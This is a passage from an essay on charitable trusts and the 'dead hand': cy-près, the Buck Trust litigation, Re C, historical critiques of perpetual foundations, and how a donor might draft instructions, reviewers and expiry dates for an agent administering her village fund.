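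Since nobody appealed, the case is only one trial court's decision. Dale thinks the foundation knew that existing law was against it and hoped to change the law on appeal. The result still shows that cy-près traditionally doesn't let money be redirected just because it would do more good elsewhere, if the donor's purpose can still be carried out. If Marta's groundwater had stayed fresh and a poorer village nearby had needed land, her agent would have been in much the same position as the foundation.

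The newer word "wasteful" might help such an agent a little, because the comments on the Uniform Trust Code allow a court to end part of a trust that has more property than its current purposes require. But the foundation never claimed that Marin had run out of worthwhile projects, and in 1983 its director wrote that good requests there exceeded the income available.

The trust also paid lawyers more than $12 million over the dispute, and the foundation's staff had to testify that grants they had once praised were inefficient. Going to court is a sensible fallback when a large fund has a real problem, but a small village fund could spend much of its money in court finding out what its founder wanted.

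### When there is no record to interpret

Sometimes the agent has no evidence to give a court. In *Re C* (1992), Mr Justice Hoffmann had to decide for a patient who had never had mental capacity. Lewison recounts that he called the record of her preferences a blank and assumed she would have been a "normal decent person", as he would assume of anyone unless evidence showed otherwise.

Hoffmann made clear in his judgment that he was using a default, not reporting a discovery about the patient. He also made clear why he needed a default and what would displace it. Someone who objects can argue that the default is unfair or produce evidence about the patient.

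If fire had destroyed all of Marta's papers and everyone who knew her had died, her agent could assume that the founder of a village fund would first want to protect the tenants who had relied on it. The agent should then report, "We found no evidence of what she would have chosen, so we protected the tenants." If it wrote "she would have wanted us to protect the tenants", readers might think it had found evidence of her wishes.

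The agent also needs a default for cases where it has plenty of evidence but the evidence conflicts. This default should determine who decides or what the agent does in the meantime. A court shouldn't have to pretend Marta was average if her letters show she was unusual in conflicting ways.

### Giving the decision to the living

All these fallbacks assume that Marta's wishes should keep controlling the land as long as anyone can work them out. Some critics of endowments have rejected that assumption.

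The French economist Turgot attacked perpetual foundations in an article for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that founders can't foresee what later generations will need and can't pass on their own enthusiasm to the people who run their foundations. If everyone who had ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, people would have had to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. He concluded that governments may redirect old foundations or abolish them.

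John Stuart Mill argued in an 1833 essay on church and corporation property that a founder's directions should bind only for his lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could be expected to foresee. In *The Dead Hand* (1880), the English lawyer Arthur Hobhouse argued that property should always have a living owner who can manage it according to present needs.

Expiry has an advantage over any method of extrapolation because it doesn't require anyone to know what Marta would have wanted. Distance and spread both tend to grow as her world disappears, and after a century the agent may know little about how she would have seen the choice. The living bear the consequences of the decision, and they can inspect the fields, argue with one another and reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

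The usual reply is that people will give less if the conditions they set can lapse. *Beyond Donor Intent* describes control over later spending as a "quid pro quo" for giving. Dale found many statements of this fear in writings on the Buck Trust, but knew of no data showing that looser rules reduce gifts. He suggested checking whether giving fell in Britain after it greatly widened cy-près in 1960.

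Charities have acted as though donors care about permanence. In November 1986, a few months after the Buck decision, a group representing American community foundations promised in a *New York Times Book Review* advertisement that a gift would always carry out its original purpose, without mentioning variance powers. This doesn't show that donors would have stopped giving if they had known about those powers. Cook, however, testified that he wouldn't have recommended the San Francisco Foundation to Buck if he had known about its variance power.

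The fear of discouraging gifts is therefore a better argument against surprising donors than against letting their terms expire. A donor who knows that her terms will bind for only fifty years can accept the limit, spend the money sooner, or give it to someone else. If a court imposes a new limit after her death, she has none of these choices, and other donors may wonder what will happen to their own gifts.

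Another objection is that the living may use expiry to get rid of purposes that were always unpopular but still work. Mill himself defended endowments in 1869, partly because they let people support ideas and experiments that the majority wouldn't pay for. An expiry rule should therefore take effect late enough to give an unusual purpose a fair trial, and it shouldn't hand the money to whoever is in power that year.

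The law already lets some of a donor's terms expire. Suppose Marta's deed gave the money to her family if the farming ever failed. Under the Uniform Trust Code, such a clause overrides the court's cy-près power only if it takes effect within 21 years of the trust's creation or returns the money to a donor who is still alive. After thirty years, the court could keep the money in charity despite the clause. The drafters wanted to avoid the legal complications of such remote claims. The Kansas committee disagreed and kept its state's rule, which gives priority to the donor's own alternative plan.

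Imposing a general expiry date that Marta never agreed to would be a public decision to limit the power of the dead. It may be a good one, but her agent has no authority to make it. An agent that thinks thirty years is long enough should ask a court or legislature to act, and should keep to her terms until one does.

### What to write while alive

A principal can avoid much of this trouble with a page of instructions. Marta might have written:

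> The fund is for keeping local families on the land. I would like them to farm around the village, but if they can't, the fund should keep them farming elsewhere. My trustee may correct my mistakes about facts, including facts about what happens after my death. It may not act on a guess about how my values would have changed. Nobody who would profit from a change may decide on it. If my trustee can't tell what I would have chosen, it should rent out the fields one year at a time and ask the reviewer. Forty years after my death, the reviewer and the tenants may agree on any charitable purpose that helps this district.

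The opening sentences rank the two things she cared about, which her real instruction never did. With that ranking, the agent would have known to look for land elsewhere and avoided most of the argument about the letters. The next two sentences specify which kinds of extrapolation she permits. Another principal might allow more, for example by writing, "I am trying to learn to love the marshes, and you may assume that I succeeded." Someone who wants no extrapolation should say so and add what the agent should do when the instruction fails.

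Worked examples help because general statements leave much open. Marta could say what she would want if a company bought up the fields and farmed them well, if the young families all moved to the city, or if the fund became twenty times as valuable. Buck's will did not cover the last case. Dale suggests a sentence that might have covered it, stating that the limit to Marin applied whatever the estate was worth. The examples should include some changes the principal would refuse, or a hopeful agent may read them all as permission.

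She could also answer a few more examples and seal her answers in an envelope. After her death, the agent would use its method to predict them before opening it. Five or ten answers are too few to measure accuracy well, but repeated mistakes would be a reason not to trust the method with her money. This test would be particularly useful if the agent were an AI system, provided its training data didn't include the sealed answers.

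The reviewer should be someone who can understand the evidence and has nothing to gain from the result. A sister or friend may know Marta best but could die before the salt arrives, so the document should say how to appoint a successor. It should also define the reviewer's job, for example to approve a sale only if the trustee has shown the evidence on both sides and the probability it requires before acting. Otherwise the reviewer may substitute a personal opinion. The principal can set that probability herself, or at least say whether she would regret a mistaken move more than a missed opportunity.

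A lawyer should check all this, because a principal can't override every legal rule. For example, under the Uniform Trust Code, a court can end a trust that is too small to justify its running costs, even if the founder forbade it.

The expiry date should suit the purpose. A fund to repair a roof may need ten years, while one that plants oak trees may need a hundred and fifty. Marta might have chosen forty years because children born in the village at her death would be old enough by then to run its farms. She could also have required the reviewer to consult the tenants two years before the date, so that none of them would plant an orchard on land the fund was about to sell.
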